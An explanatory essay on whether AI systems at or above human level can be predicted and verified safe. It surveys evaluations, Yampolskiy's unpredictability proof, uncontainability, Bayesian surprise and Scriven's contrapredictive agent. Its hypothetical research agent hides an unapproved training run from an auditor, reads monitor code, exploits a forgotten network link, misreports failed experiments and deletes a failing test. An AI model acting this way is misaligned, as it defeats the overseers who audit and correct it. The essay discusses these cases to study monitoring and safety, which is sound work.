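# Predicting the behaviour of AI systems at or above human-level intelligence, and verifying that they are safe

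## What is being predicted, and what verification means

Predicting an AI system's behaviour means saying in advance what it will do, what effects it will have, or how often it will go wrong. Verifying that it is safe means establishing that it meets a stated safety requirement. Engineers do both for bridges, aircraft and ordinary software. Many writers doubt that either is possible for an AI system that is at least as capable as the people checking it, because such a system may do things nobody thought of, or finish acting before anyone can respond. That doubt combines several claims, some of which have much better evidence than others.

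Human-level general intelligence means the ability to do most of the intellectual work that people can do, across fields. A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual field. Both definitions concern only ability, not whether the system is conscious, thinks as people do, or has aims that anyone would approve of.

The AI systems of December 2026 do not fit neatly under either definition. The leading ones are large language models, which are neural networks that produce text piece by piece. Many of them work as agents that carry out long tasks by writing and running code. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates them by how long people need for the tasks that the models can complete. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that this length doubled every four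 months on METR's original plot and that some abilities are still growing exponentially. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities are also getting harder to measure. Progress has been quickest where a computer can check the answer, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds the recent speed-up concentrated in programming and mathematics. The models did worse on work that calls for judgement. When METR had them design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. AI now also speeds up AI development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the developer of the Claude models for 11 weeks. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the assessment found that models were improving on well-defined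 tasks at about twice the earlier pace, within a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

### Why the makers do not simply know

A programmer who writes a payroll program decides what it does in each case and can point to the line responsible. Nobody writes a neural network's behaviour this way. Its developers choose a structure, training data and a measure of success, and a training algorithm then adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs score well. The developers have all the weights, but they have no readable account of what the network will do with an input that nobody has tried.

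The British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) wrote that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what went on inside it, but might still predict its behaviour to some extent. People similarly predict dogs quite well without any theory of the canine brain. Turing also gave an example of behaviour that is hard to predict from observation alone. He had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its answer to an untried number. The program's author could work out the answer by tracing through the steps.

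Unlike Turing's program, a language model need not produce the same output each time it gets the same input. At each step the network computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the draw favours the most likely piece. At zero, the same input should in theory always produce the same output. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), using 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 simulated customer-service tasks, with temperature at zero wherever the provider let users set it. Results still varied from run to run. Part of the cause is that computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of addition changes with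 the load on the server. For the newer "reasoning" models, which do not let users set the temperature, ordinary sampling may also explain some of the variation.

Their measure of consistency on a task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. An agent that succeeds in four of five runs scores only 0.36. Scores stayed low for all the models, and the smaller models often matched or beat the larger ones, perhaps because a more capable model can approach a task in more ways.

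A model's behaviour also depends on its context, which includes its instructions, the files it has opened and the results of its earlier steps. When Rabanser and colleagues reworded each instruction in five ways without changing its meaning, performance changed, much more for some models than for others. An agent on a long task writes much of its own context, so a small difference on the first day can lead to quite different behaviour on the third.

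### Four targets of prediction

Suppose a company gives an AI agent an account on its computing cluster and asks it to find a cheaper way to train the company's next model. The agent spends several days reading code, proposing changes, running experiments and studying the results, with little supervision. People at the company might want to know four things about this research agent.

| Target | Claim about the research agent | What would show the claim wrong |
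|---|---|---|
| Action prediction: which particular step the system will take | Its next command will start a run with half the usual amount of data | It enters a different command |
| Outcome prediction: what state of affairs it will bring about, whatever the steps | By Friday it will have a training method that costs 10% less | Friday comes without such a method |
| Rate prediction: how often a kind of behaviour will occur | In 2 of every 1,000 assignments it will report a failed experiment as a success | Over many assignments the share is clearly higher or lower |
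| Bound: what it will never do, under stated conditions | It will never send data out of the company while its machines have no connection to the outside | It does so once, with the condition in force |

Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. Even predictions of actions can be more or less detailed. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents chose similar kinds of action from one run to the next but took them in a different order. A forecaster may therefore do well at predicting the mix of commands that the research agent will use over a week, but probably not at predicting its fortieth command.

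An accurate average success rate can still leave out what a user most needs to know, which is when the system will fail. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which sets out a research field of that name, describes six hypothetical driving systems with the same average performance of 62.5%. One has trouble on winding roads and another in fog, while two fail in no simple pattern. A passenger can avoid most of the first system's failures by choosing a straight road, but has no similar way to avoid the failures of the two without a pattern.

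Unlike the rest, bounds may hold for reasons that have nothing to do with the system's reasoning. If the research agent's machines really have no connection to the outside, the agent can't send anything out, however clever its plans, and nobody needs to predict its commands to know this. But the bound applies only while the machines are isolated. If the agent discovers a forgotten network link, the bound as stated is still true, but it no longer protects the company.

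### Who predicts, with what, and when

None of these questions has an answer until someone says who is doing the predicting. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* builds this into a formula. Let *V* stand for the result of interest, such as whether a task succeeds or a response is safe, and let *v* be the value that it turns out to take. A predictor gives probabilities *p̂* for *V*, and a scoring rule *S* penalises it according to how far those probabilities lie from *v*. The unpredictability of the system is then

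*Q* = min E[*S*(*p̂*, *v*)],

the lowest average penalty that any predictor can reach, where the minimum runs over a chosen family of predictors with a fixed budget of data, computing power and time. Change the family or the budget and *Q* changes, though the system stays the same.

If chance plays no part and the family includes every computable predictor, *Q* is zero, because a predictor could in principle run an exact copy of the system first. If chance does play a part, even the best predictor has some error. For example, if an event has a true probability of 0.7 and the penalty is the squared error, the ideal forecaster answers 0.7 every time and incurs an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A predictable system is not necessarily a good one, since a system that fails every time also has a *Q* of zero.

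The predictor may be a person, a second AI model, or the system itself. A research agent could predict its own reliability by simply attaching a confidence to each result. Rabanser and colleagues had agents rate their confidence that they had finished a task. Recent models were better calibrated, meaning that when they said 80%, they succeeded closer to 80% of the time. Telling their own successes from their failures is a separate skill. A model that answers "70%" for every task can be perfectly calibrated if it succeeds on 70% of them, but its answers don't help anyone decide which results to check. This skill had generally improved on the customer-service tasks, but on the general-assistant tasks it showed no clear improvement and got worse in some recent models.

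Unequal resources matter just as much between people, since a company, an outside evaluator and the public may assess the same models with different access to evidence. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic supplied a private version of its August report and much unpublished data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A member of the public cannot repeat that assessment. In the companion study of research speed, METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

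Finally, predictions differ in when they are made. Later predictions are easier, but they leave less time to act on the result. Before training, there is no system to examine, so a forecaster has to extrapolate from earlier models and from the planned amounts of data and computing power. After training but before release, people can run the system, but they must guess what situations it will meet. During operation, a monitor can observe the actual situation and may see the research agent's proposed command before the computer executes it. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls this kind of predictor reactive and notes that its task is easier.

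### Testing, verification and distribution shift

Testing means running a system on chosen cases and observing what it does. Verification means establishing that the system meets a stated requirement, and formal verification does so by mathematical proof. Testing can also verify a system when there are few enough cases to try them all. The research agent has too many possible inputs for this, since any file it opens is part of its input.

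Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its requirements, from validation, which checks whether it serves the purpose people had in mind. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) gives an example of a system that would pass the first check and fail the second. A bottle factory is programmed to maximize productivity and does so throughout, but the owner is bankrupted by unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

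*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that full verification is no longer feasible for general-purpose AI, partly because no one has a specification to verify against. That seems right for a requirement like "the research agent behaves well", which nobody knows how to write out in full. The argument is much weaker for a requirement like "the research agent changes no file outside its own folder", which fits on one line and which an operating system can enforce. A safety case, which is a structured argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use, can draw on this second kind of requirement.

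Test results may also fail to carry over to real use because of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which people test a system and those in which they use it. The company might test the research agent on a copy of its cluster with dummy data, then move it to the real cluster, where it finds colleagues' experiments, working passwords and a deadline. Whether the agent makes false reports at the same rate there depends on which of these differences affect its behaviour, and intuition is a poor guide to that. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, most models coped well with failing tools and renamed data fields, which a software engineer would expect to cause problems, but many did worse when the instructions were merely rephrased.

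### From Wiener to Vinge

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), described an early form of the worry in a December 1959 lecture. He disputed the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. He cited a checkers program that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the person who had programmed it, using tactics its maker might not foresee at all, though he admitted it was still clumsy in the endgame.

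Wiener's conclusion was more careful than many later versions, because he allowed that people may understand any machine they build "sooner or later". He feared that they would do so only after the machine had finished its task. An off switch does not help people who cannot tell when to use it. In the terms above, Wiener gave up on action prediction and worried about outcomes that people would notice too late. He therefore wanted people to be very sure that a machine's purpose was the one they really desired before they started a machine they could not interrupt in time.

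In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge expected technology to produce greater-than-human intelligence, and said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He thought such an intelligence would speed up progress, including the creation of still greater intelligences, an idea he took from the statistician I. J. Good. Vinge compared this change to the one that separated humans from other animals. Animals can adapt, but often no faster than natural selection allows, whereas people can try out possibilities in their heads. He called the change the singularity and concluded that beyond it "our models must be discarded".

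This is a claim about outcomes for a whole civilisation. Wiener's checkers program does not support it, because a programmer who cannot foresee the program's moves can still foresee that it will win. Vinge's evidence was largely the experience of fellow science-fiction writers, who felt "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate. That may reflect the demands of plotting a novel as much as the limits of forecasting. The same essay nevertheless predicts that physical confinement would not hold a superhuman mind, and that rules strict enough to make one safe would also make it less able than its unrestricted rivals. Yampolskiy (2019) later claimed in *Unpredictability of AI* that it is impossible to predict the specific actions of a smarter system.

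## Whether a less intelligent observer can foresee a smarter agent's actions

Yampolskiy defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently predict what specific actions" a system will choose in pursuit of its aims, "even if we know terminal goals of the system" (the goals it pursues for their own sake). This standard for prediction is so high that a forecaster who got 95 of every 100 actions right would still fail. Yampolskiy concedes that "better-than-random statistical analysis" may be possible. He thinks the limits on such analysis are most severe for superintelligent systems in novel domains.

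His proof takes only a few sentences. Set out in steps, it is this:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Whoever can predict those decisions can also make them.
3. Whoever can make the same decisions as a superintelligence is as intelligent as it is.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is more intelligent than any person.
5. The person would then be both as intelligent as the superintelligence and less intelligent, which is a contradiction. So no person can accurately predict its decisions.

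Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, a result about what no single algorithm can decide for every program, but the proof does not use it.

Even if every step of the proof holds, its conclusion is modest. The title of the 2020 journal version refers to the impossibility of accurately predicting "All Actions of a Smarter Agent". If nobody can predict all of a system's actions, every forecaster will get at least one wrong. The proof does not establish how many they will get wrong, or whether those errors will matter.

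The same reasoning is more convincing in chess. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play at least as well as it does by making the predicted moves. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* makes the same point about the program Stockfish 17, and adds that the winner would be easy to predict (an instance of Vingean uncertainty). Chess suits the argument unusually well, because anyone who knows the right move can make it and a single rating captures most of what people mean by skill. But even in chess, the argument needs a forecaster who is right in every position. A beginner can predict Stockfish's reply when it has only one legal move. Yampolskiy notes as further evidence that the developers of Deep Blue and of AlphaZero did not know what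 their systems would do on every turn, but this doesn't show how many moves they could have predicted correctly.

### From predicting a decision to being as intelligent

A child with Stockfish on a phone can predict every move of another copy of Stockfish if both copies search to the same fixed depth, each on a single processor. The child can also play just as well as that other copy by copying the phone's moves. This doesn't make the child a brilliant chess player. The child and the phone together match Stockfish, and the definition of superintelligence doesn't rule that out, since it compares the system only with people. A defender of the proof could answer that the phone is doing the predicting, but then the proof covers only people working without machines, and no AI developer works that way.

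Running a copy is harder with the research agent described earlier. The copy would need the same files, the same replies from the cluster and the same random draws, and any small difference could change its later actions. Repeated runs of the same task give varying results, so a single run of a copy shows only what the agent might do, and it takes many runs to estimate how often the agent does it. Such runs are good evidence for predicting rates but much weaker evidence about what its fortieth command will be. Copying a dangerous system also creates a safety problem, because the copy is dangerous too. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay on what they call the prediction problem, raise this worry about any controller that has the same structure as the AI it is meant to control.

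An observer may be able to predict an agent's actions without reproducing its reasoning. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that someone who knew a person's brain states in enough detail could in principle predict whether that person would choose pasta or ratatouille for dinner. The developers of a neural network can record every number it computes, though at present they can interpret only some of them. Sometimes the observer does not need these numbers, because the agent writes down its plan. If the research agent writes "next I will try half the data" in its notes, a manager who reads them can predict the next command, even if the agent took hours to choose the experiment and the manager could not have thought of it. But the notes may be incomplete or misleading, and the manager can make the prediction only shortly before the agent acts.

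Habits also let people predict choices that they could not have made themselves. Suppose an agent nearly always runs the existing tests before it edits a file. If its next task is to fix a bug, an intern who has noticed this habit can predict its first command without knowing how to fix the bug. He could imitate that first step, but not the later steps that require intelligence. Successful prediction would imply equal intelligence only if the forecaster were also right about the hard decisions, including those in situations that nobody has seen before.

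A second machine could forecast the agent instead. It might use more computing power than the agent and yet be useless for any other task. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call the existence of such a "stupid but complex" predictor purely stipulative, and warn that if the predictor were itself generally intelligent, someone would have to predict the predictor. Their doubt is fair in that nobody has shown such a machine working on a superintelligence. But the chess program Stockfish plays better than any person and can do nothing else, so great ability at one task does not require general intelligence. It is an open empirical question whether forecasting a highly capable agent is enough like chess for a narrow machine to do it, and the proof assumes that it is not.

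The proof also ranks minds on a single scale of intelligence. Yudkowsky gives two cases that do not fit this ranking well. An AI that is less competent than people overall may still surprise them, because it searches possibilities that people handle poorly. A perfect tic-tac-toe player, however intelligent, can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. Unpredictability therefore depends on the domain and on how the system searches it, as well as on who is smarter.

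Given these points, the remaining claim is that no unaided person can foresee, without error, every decision of a system that is better than people at everything those decisions require. This is probably true, but it nearly restates the definitions. It does not establish Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", because a bound such as the one on sending data out of an isolated network holds whatever the research agent decides to do. A more worrying claim would be that observers will often be wrong about the steps that matter most. That may well be correct, but supporting it would take evidence about how often forecasters fail, and on which actions.

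### What behaviour alone can reveal

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives a more exact limit on what an observer who can watch an agent but cannot look inside it can infer about its choices in a new environment. The paper assumes that the agent has an internal model of the world, that this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where the observer has watched the agent, and that the agent picks whatever its model rates best. The observer may have unlimited data and computing power.

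Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. In the data, 40% of patients have good blood pressure. All of them do well on treatment 1, and half do well on treatment 0. Among the remaining 60%, a third do well on either treatment. The hospital now wants to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everyone good blood pressure. Which treatment will the AI prefer?

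For the original 40% nothing has changed. For the other 60%, nobody has seen how they respond to either treatment once their blood pressure is good, so the AI's model could contain any belief about them that fits the data. At one extreme, the AI believes that all of them would do well on treatment 0 and none on treatment 1. The advantage of treatment 1 over treatment 0, in the share of all patients who do well, is then

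0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4.

At the other extreme, the AI believes the reverse, and the advantage is (0.4 + 0.6) − 0.2 = 0.8. The advantage under the AI's actual model lies somewhere between these two values, so the observer could not rule out either choice even after watching the AI treat another million patients of the original kind.

The answer changes if the new situation is common in the old data. Suppose 90% of patients had good blood pressure from the start, with the same success rates among them. The lowest possible advantage of treatment 1 would then be 0.9 − (0.45 + 0.1) = 0.35. This is above zero, so the observer could be certain that the AI would not choose treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable when an observer can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable when the observer can rule out all but one. Weak predictability is often enough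 for safety, as long as the observer can rule out the harmful decision.

This supports pessimism better than Yampolskiy's proof does, and it does not depend on intelligence. A doctor far more intelligent than the medical AI would face the same range from −0.4 to 0.8. The obstacle is a lack of information about what the AI believes, combined with distribution shift. Designing and inferring the AI's internal model could address this, and Bellot and colleagues take their results as a reason to work on both. However, the guarantee holds only if the agent chooses the option its model rates best. A language model that sometimes picks a worse option by accident could choose treatment 0 in the case where the arithmetic excludes it.

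### Options that nobody would recognise

Everyone knows the medical AI's two options, but people may not know what a more capable system could do. Yudkowsky calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people cannot hold all of its possible strategies in their minds and so cannot say precisely what it can and cannot do. In his example, a beginner playing against a strong chess program cannot imagine everything it might do on the board, but knows that it will not reach out and knock the board over. The program is uncontainable within chess but containable in the wider world.

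Something can be unpredictable without being uncontainable, although Yampolskiy treats the two terms as synonyms. Nobody can predict the toss of a fair coin, for example, but anyone can list its two results and prepare for both. An observer has no such complete list for an uncontainable agent. A team that knows all of an agent's options can check the safety of each in advance, even without knowing which one the agent will take. If the list has gaps, the agent may take an option that nobody checked.

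In this ordinary or weak form, people fail to think of an option but could see its merit if someone showed it to them. A chess player, for example, may not foresee a stronger player's clever sacrifice but can often see why it works once the stronger player explains it. In the strong form, the agent relies on facts that people don't know, so they would not expect the strategy to work even if they saw it in full. The companion article *strong uncontainability* imagines asking someone from the 10th century how people of the 20th century might cool a house. That person might suggest moving somewhere colder or diverting a stream through the living room. Even with the exact blueprint of an air conditioner, they would have no reason to think it would cool anything, because they don't know how pressure relates to temperature or that electricity can drive a motor.

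Human review protects less well against this strong form. A manager who approves each of the research agent's commands before it runs can stop a command whose effect is clear. But a command that exploits an unknown property of the hardware might look pointless and therefore harmless.

*Strong uncontainability* lists reasons to think strong uncontainability is likely and reasons to think it is not. One reason to think it likely is that some domains, above all human psychology, are complicated and poorly understood, and the tricks people have already found there were often surprising. Earlier generations were also wrong about which natural laws they knew, and there is no obvious reason why the present one should be the first to know them all. On the other side, people know some domains very well. Chemists understand ordinary reactions and the physics beneath them well enough to be confident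 that no agent will turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. The absence of visible alien civilisations is also weak evidence against some undiscovered powers, such as faster-than-light travel.

The air conditioner example supports the pessimists less than it may seem to. It compares two periods separated by a thousand years of experiments, and even the most brilliant person of the 10th century could not have designed an air conditioner without learning the results of those experiments. An AI system must usually discover unknown facts before it can use them, and its experiments may leave records that people can study. People can also learn from a working example, as a 10th-century sceptic could by feeling the cold air from an air conditioner and then following an explanation of it. The article raises, without settling, the more troubling possibility of a strategy that no explanation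 could make clear to a human, just as no explanation would make the air conditioner clear to a chimpanzee.

No agent is strongly uncontainable at tic-tac-toe, so no agent is strongly uncontainable in every domain. But a program plays the game on a physical machine, and Yudkowsky imagines one that uses its own transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and pays a bystander to punch its opponent. The rules of the game restrict the program only if its hardware and connections do too.

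### Measuring surprise

Yampolskiy suggests a way to put a number on unpredictability, called Bayesian surprise. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, define it as the amount by which an observation changes an observer's beliefs. The observer starts with a probability *P*(*M*) for each hypothesis *M* about the world. After an observation *D*, Bayes' theorem turns this into a new probability *P*(*M*|*D*). The surprise is the distance between the two sets of beliefs:

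*S*(*D*) = ∫ *P*(*M*|*D*) log₂ [*P*(*M*|*D*) / *P*(*M*)] d*M*.

With a short list of hypotheses, the integral becomes a sum. Suppose an engineer thinks the research agent is equally likely to be careful or to cut corners. The agent then deletes a test that its code had failed, and the engineer's probability that it cuts corners rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The surprise is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 "wows", the unit named by Itti and Baldi. One wow corresponds to a twofold change in the probability of a single hypothesis.

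A very improbable action may produce no Bayesian surprise. Suppose the agent needs an arbitrary number between one and a million to start a simulation, and picks 483,920. The engineer had one chance in a million of predicting that, so the Shannon surprise, which measures only how improbable an observation was, is log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits. But a careful agent and a careless one were equally likely to pick the number, so the engineer's beliefs about the agent do not change and the Bayesian surprise is zero. For the same reason, as Itti and Baldi note, a screen of randomly coloured pixels soon stops being surprising, although nobody can predict the next pixel. According to *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022), Shannon surprise depends on the observer's beliefs only through the probability they give to the observation, while Bayesian surprise depends on the whole distribution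 of beliefs.

When *D* is one of a countable set of possible actions, its Bayesian surprise can never exceed its Shannon surprise, −log₂ *P*(*D*). This is because *P*(*M*|*D*)/*P*(*M*) equals *P*(*D*|*M*)/*P*(*D*) by Bayes' theorem, and *P*(*D*|*M*) is at most 1. An action that greatly changes an observer's beliefs must therefore have seemed improbable beforehand, but an improbable action need not change those beliefs much.

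Bayesian surprise is therefore the wrong measure for Yampolskiy's own definition, which counts failing to predict 483,920 as a failure. It is more useful for safety than that definition, because the engineer needs to know whether the agent cuts corners but doesn't need to know the number. Its main drawback is that it works only with hypotheses the observer already has. If the engineer never considered that the agent might have found a forgotten network link, there is no probability to update, and cognitive uncontainability is a problem of this kind.

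Yampolskiy also proposes, as a rough rule, that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between predictor and agent. He gives no data for this. Itti and Baldi tested their measure of surprise on where eight people looked while watching video clips, which has little to do with forecasting an intelligent agent. The rule also conflicts with the cases of the perfect tic-tac-toe player, which surprises nobody, and the less competent AI that surprises people anyway.

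### When the agent wants to prove its predictor wrong

Yampolskiy's proof does not apply to a system that is only as intelligent as the people observing it. An older argument, from *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965), does not depend on a difference in intelligence. Scriven considered a "contrapredictive" person, whose strongest motive is to falsify whatever a predictor says about him.

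Suppose the research agent wants to hide an unapproved training run on one of two machines, and an auditor has time to search only one. The agent cares more about escaping the auditor than about which machine is faster. If it picked a machine at random, the auditor would find the run half the time, or 1/*n* of the time with *n* machines. If the agent can reconstruct the auditor's reasoning, it can do better by always using a machine that the auditor will not search. Scriven puts the gain over random choice at *u*/*n*, where *u* is the value of surprising the predictor (here, the auditor), so the gain is large with two machines and small with a hundred.

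His proof assumes that the agent chooses rationally between at least two options that are really open to it, and wants above all to falsify the prediction. It also assumes that the agent knows all the information the auditor is using and has time to work out what follows from it before acting. Suppose this information implies that the agent will use machine A. The agent works this out and uses machine B, so the information implied something false. The auditor's information therefore either contains an error or implies no prediction, and giving the auditor more information makes no difference if the agent gets it too.

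Making the prediction less specific helps little. A bystander can safely say that the agent will not use the machine the auditor predicted, but with a hundred machines this rules out only one. Predicting a frequency is no safer, because an agent that works out that the auditor predicted 70% for machine A can use machine A 30% of the time instead. Scriven allows that the auditor may succeed with information that the agent doesn't know about. He advises saving such information until the stakes are high, since using it may reveal it to the agent. He also applies the argument to computers, because a contrapredictive motive is simple to program.

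Scriven's proof has a gap, which the philosopher David Lewis and his co-author Jane Richardson found within a year or so. In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, they observe that the predictor and the agent must each finish a calculation about the other. Let *p* be the amount of calculation the predictor can do, and *a* the amount the agent can do. The predictor has to work out what the agent will do, including all of the agent's calculations, so the amount it needs depends on *a*. The agent has to duplicate the predictor's work, so the amount it needs depends on *p*. Scriven's conclusion requires that some values of *p* and *a* allow both to finish. Lewis and Richardson call this assumption the Compatibility Premise and find no reason to accept it. It fails, for example, if each side needs to do at least one step more than the other, since *p* and *a* cannot each be greater than the other.

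Without that premise, the result depends on who finishes calculating. If only the predictor does, the agent never learns the prediction and the prediction is correct. If the predictor does not finish, it has to guess. Lewis and Richardson accept that for any given predictor there could be an agent it fails to predict, but for any given agent there could also be a predictor that succeeds. Scriven made the much stronger claim that a single agent could defeat every possible predictor. He might defend it by giving the agent unlimited time, so that it always waits until it has duplicated the prediction. But then predictors could have unlimited time too, and both would go on calculating for ever, which Lewis and Richardson deny is possible even in principle.

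An agent that can see a prediction of its action can make that prediction false, even if the predictor has unlimited computing power. In *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, Rummens and Cuypers (2009) imagine a predictor that must write down 0 or 1 at a fixed time, and an agent that reads the answer and then does the opposite. The agent doesn't need to be intelligent, since a trivial program can print 1 when it receives 0, and 0 when it receives 1.

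If the predictor writes 0 whenever it cannot find a consistent answer, everyone can foresee that the program will print 1. The predictor can foresee this too, but it cannot write it down without making it false. Rummens and Cuypers conclude that the problem arises because the prediction is an event in the same world as the action. Astronomers don't face this problem when they predict Jupiter's orbit, because their calculations have no noticeable effect on it. Rummens and Cuypers present their conclusion as a correction to Lewis and Richardson, but the disagreement is small. Lewis and Richardson also accept that a contrapredictive agent will defy a prediction it hears, and Rummens and Cuypers grant that when the predictor and the agent both need time to calculate, the accuracy of the final prediction depends on the details of the two machines.

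Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a related idea to argue that nobody can prove an advanced AI safe. They assume that no intelligent system can know for certain how its deliberation will end before it deliberates. If a fairly simple procedure could predict whether an AI would act safely, a sufficiently intelligent AI could run the procedure on itself and learn the result early. They conclude that no such procedure exists. They admit that the argument does not rule out probabilistic predictions, because people often know with some confidence what they will decide. The argument also fails for many bounds on what an agent can achieve, because the agent can know these bounds without knowing how its deliberation will end. A prisoner in a locked cell can be sure of still being there at noon before deciding anything, and the research agent can likewise know that it will send no data out of an isolated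 network.

### Systems at human level

When a system is about as intelligent as its observers, whether they can foresee its actions depends less on general intelligence than on what each side knows, how much each can calculate before the deadline, and whether the agent is trying to defeat the prediction. Usually the agent will not be trying to. Scriven accepts that much behaviour is predictable even when the subject knows the prediction, and his example of a rational, benevolent person would also describe a well-behaved research agent. Prediction is hard when an agent gains by evading its overseers, and these cases, though less common, matter disproportionately to safety.

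In those cases, the company has advantages that people lack when predicting one another. It can save the agent's exact state, run a copy on a faster computer with the same inputs and random draws, and see what the copy does at the deadline. Even if the agent spends all its time trying to duplicate the company's reasoning, the copy does the same and stops at the same point. This is the situation in which Lewis and Richardson's predictor finishes and the agent does not. But the company must reproduce the agent's surroundings exactly and keep the result secret. If the agent can use a source of true randomness, the company can only guess, and an agent that thinks much faster than its overseers may finish its calculation first.

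Secrecy is hard to maintain because the research agent may have read published work on how companies monitor AI systems, and it may find the monitor's code on the cluster. Either would bring it closer to meeting Scriven's condition that it knows what the auditor knows. A company could therefore keep a test private, but outsiders would then find it harder to judge how good the test was.

The auditor can also reduce the number of options open to the agent. In Scriven's Cold War example, a defender that concentrates all its missiles on the right city has a 75% chance of stopping an attack. If the attacker chooses at random between two cities, that chance falls to 37.5%, and with five cities it falls to 15%. Scriven concluded that an agent should enlarge its range of options and conceal it, and that in psychology it is often more useful to know what a person could do than to look for exact laws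 of what the person will do. If an auditor cuts the number of machines an agent can reach from five to two, the chance that searching one machine will find a randomly placed run rises from a fifth to a half. If the agent can reach only one machine, the auditor knows where to look without predicting anything, provided that the list of machines is complete.

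## Predicting outcomes when the steps are unknown

*Belief in Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives an example of predicting where a process will end without predicting any of its steps. A passenger in an unfamiliar city cannot tell whether the friend driving them to the airport will turn left or right at the next junction, but still expects to get there. The passenger would be just as confident if the trip had started in another part of town. They only need to believe that the friend wants to reach the airport, can plan a route and knows the roads.

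*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, applies the idea to agents smarter than the observer. The term means being less sure of such an agent's exact actions but more sure of the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares extend this to superintelligence on If Anyone Builds It, their book's website. They expect a smarter AI to be harder to predict step by step, but more certain to reach whatever it is steering towards. If so, outcomes could be predictable even if Yampolskiy's proof about actions is sound.

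### The chess example in numbers

Chess ratings make it possible to measure the difference. Under the Elo system, a player whose rating is *D* points above the opponent's has an expected score of

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw ½. With a gap of 800 points, *E* = 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Ignoring draws, this is the chance that the stronger player wins. The observer's uncertainty about the result, in bits, is the average Shannon surprise:

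−0.99 log₂ 0.99 − 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.08.

A fair coin toss carries 1 bit. If the observer thinks the stronger player is equally likely to choose any of 30 legal moves, a single move carries log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, roughly 60 times as much as the result of the whole game. An observer who knows some chess might narrow the choice to four equally likely moves, but that still leaves 2 bits of uncertainty.

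The result becomes harder to predict as the players become more evenly matched. Uncertainty about the result is 0.44 bits at a rating gap of 400 points, 0.80 bits at 200 points, and 1 bit between equals. The observer's uncertainty about the next move need not change as the gap narrows.

These forecasts depend on ratings, which summarise the results of many past games played under the same rules. Nobody has such results for a system attempting something for the first time.

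### Why a random imitator loses

*Expected Creative Surprises* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that a forecaster who can't predict a chess player's moves but can predict who will win knows something beyond the probabilities they assign to each move. In its thought experiment, Yudkowsky, a weak player, writes down for each position the probability that the former world champion Garry Kasparov would make each legal move. A computer then picks its moves at random using those probabilities. Yudkowsky's forecast on every turn is the same for both opponents, yet he would easily beat the computer and lose badly to Kasparov.

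A surprising move also means opposite things in the two games. Arbital explains this with Deep Blue, which picks whichever move it rates highest. If it makes a move that looked poor to the observer, it must have rated that move above the observer's favourite. The observer should conclude that the move is better than it looks and expect to lose sooner. If the random imitator makes the same move, it is probably a blunder.

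A person can hold both beliefs because no one can work out all the games that might follow from a set of move probabilities. An observer who could do this would have one consistent forecast of both the moves and the result.

A commenter in *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* objects that a coin behaves this way too, though it isn't intelligent. Nobody can predict a single toss, but about half of many tosses will come up heads. That is true, but the total follows by arithmetic from the probabilities of the individual tosses. The random imitator shows that Kasparov's results do not follow in this way from an observer's move probabilities. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* points out that the forecaster also has to know that Kasparov is trying to win.

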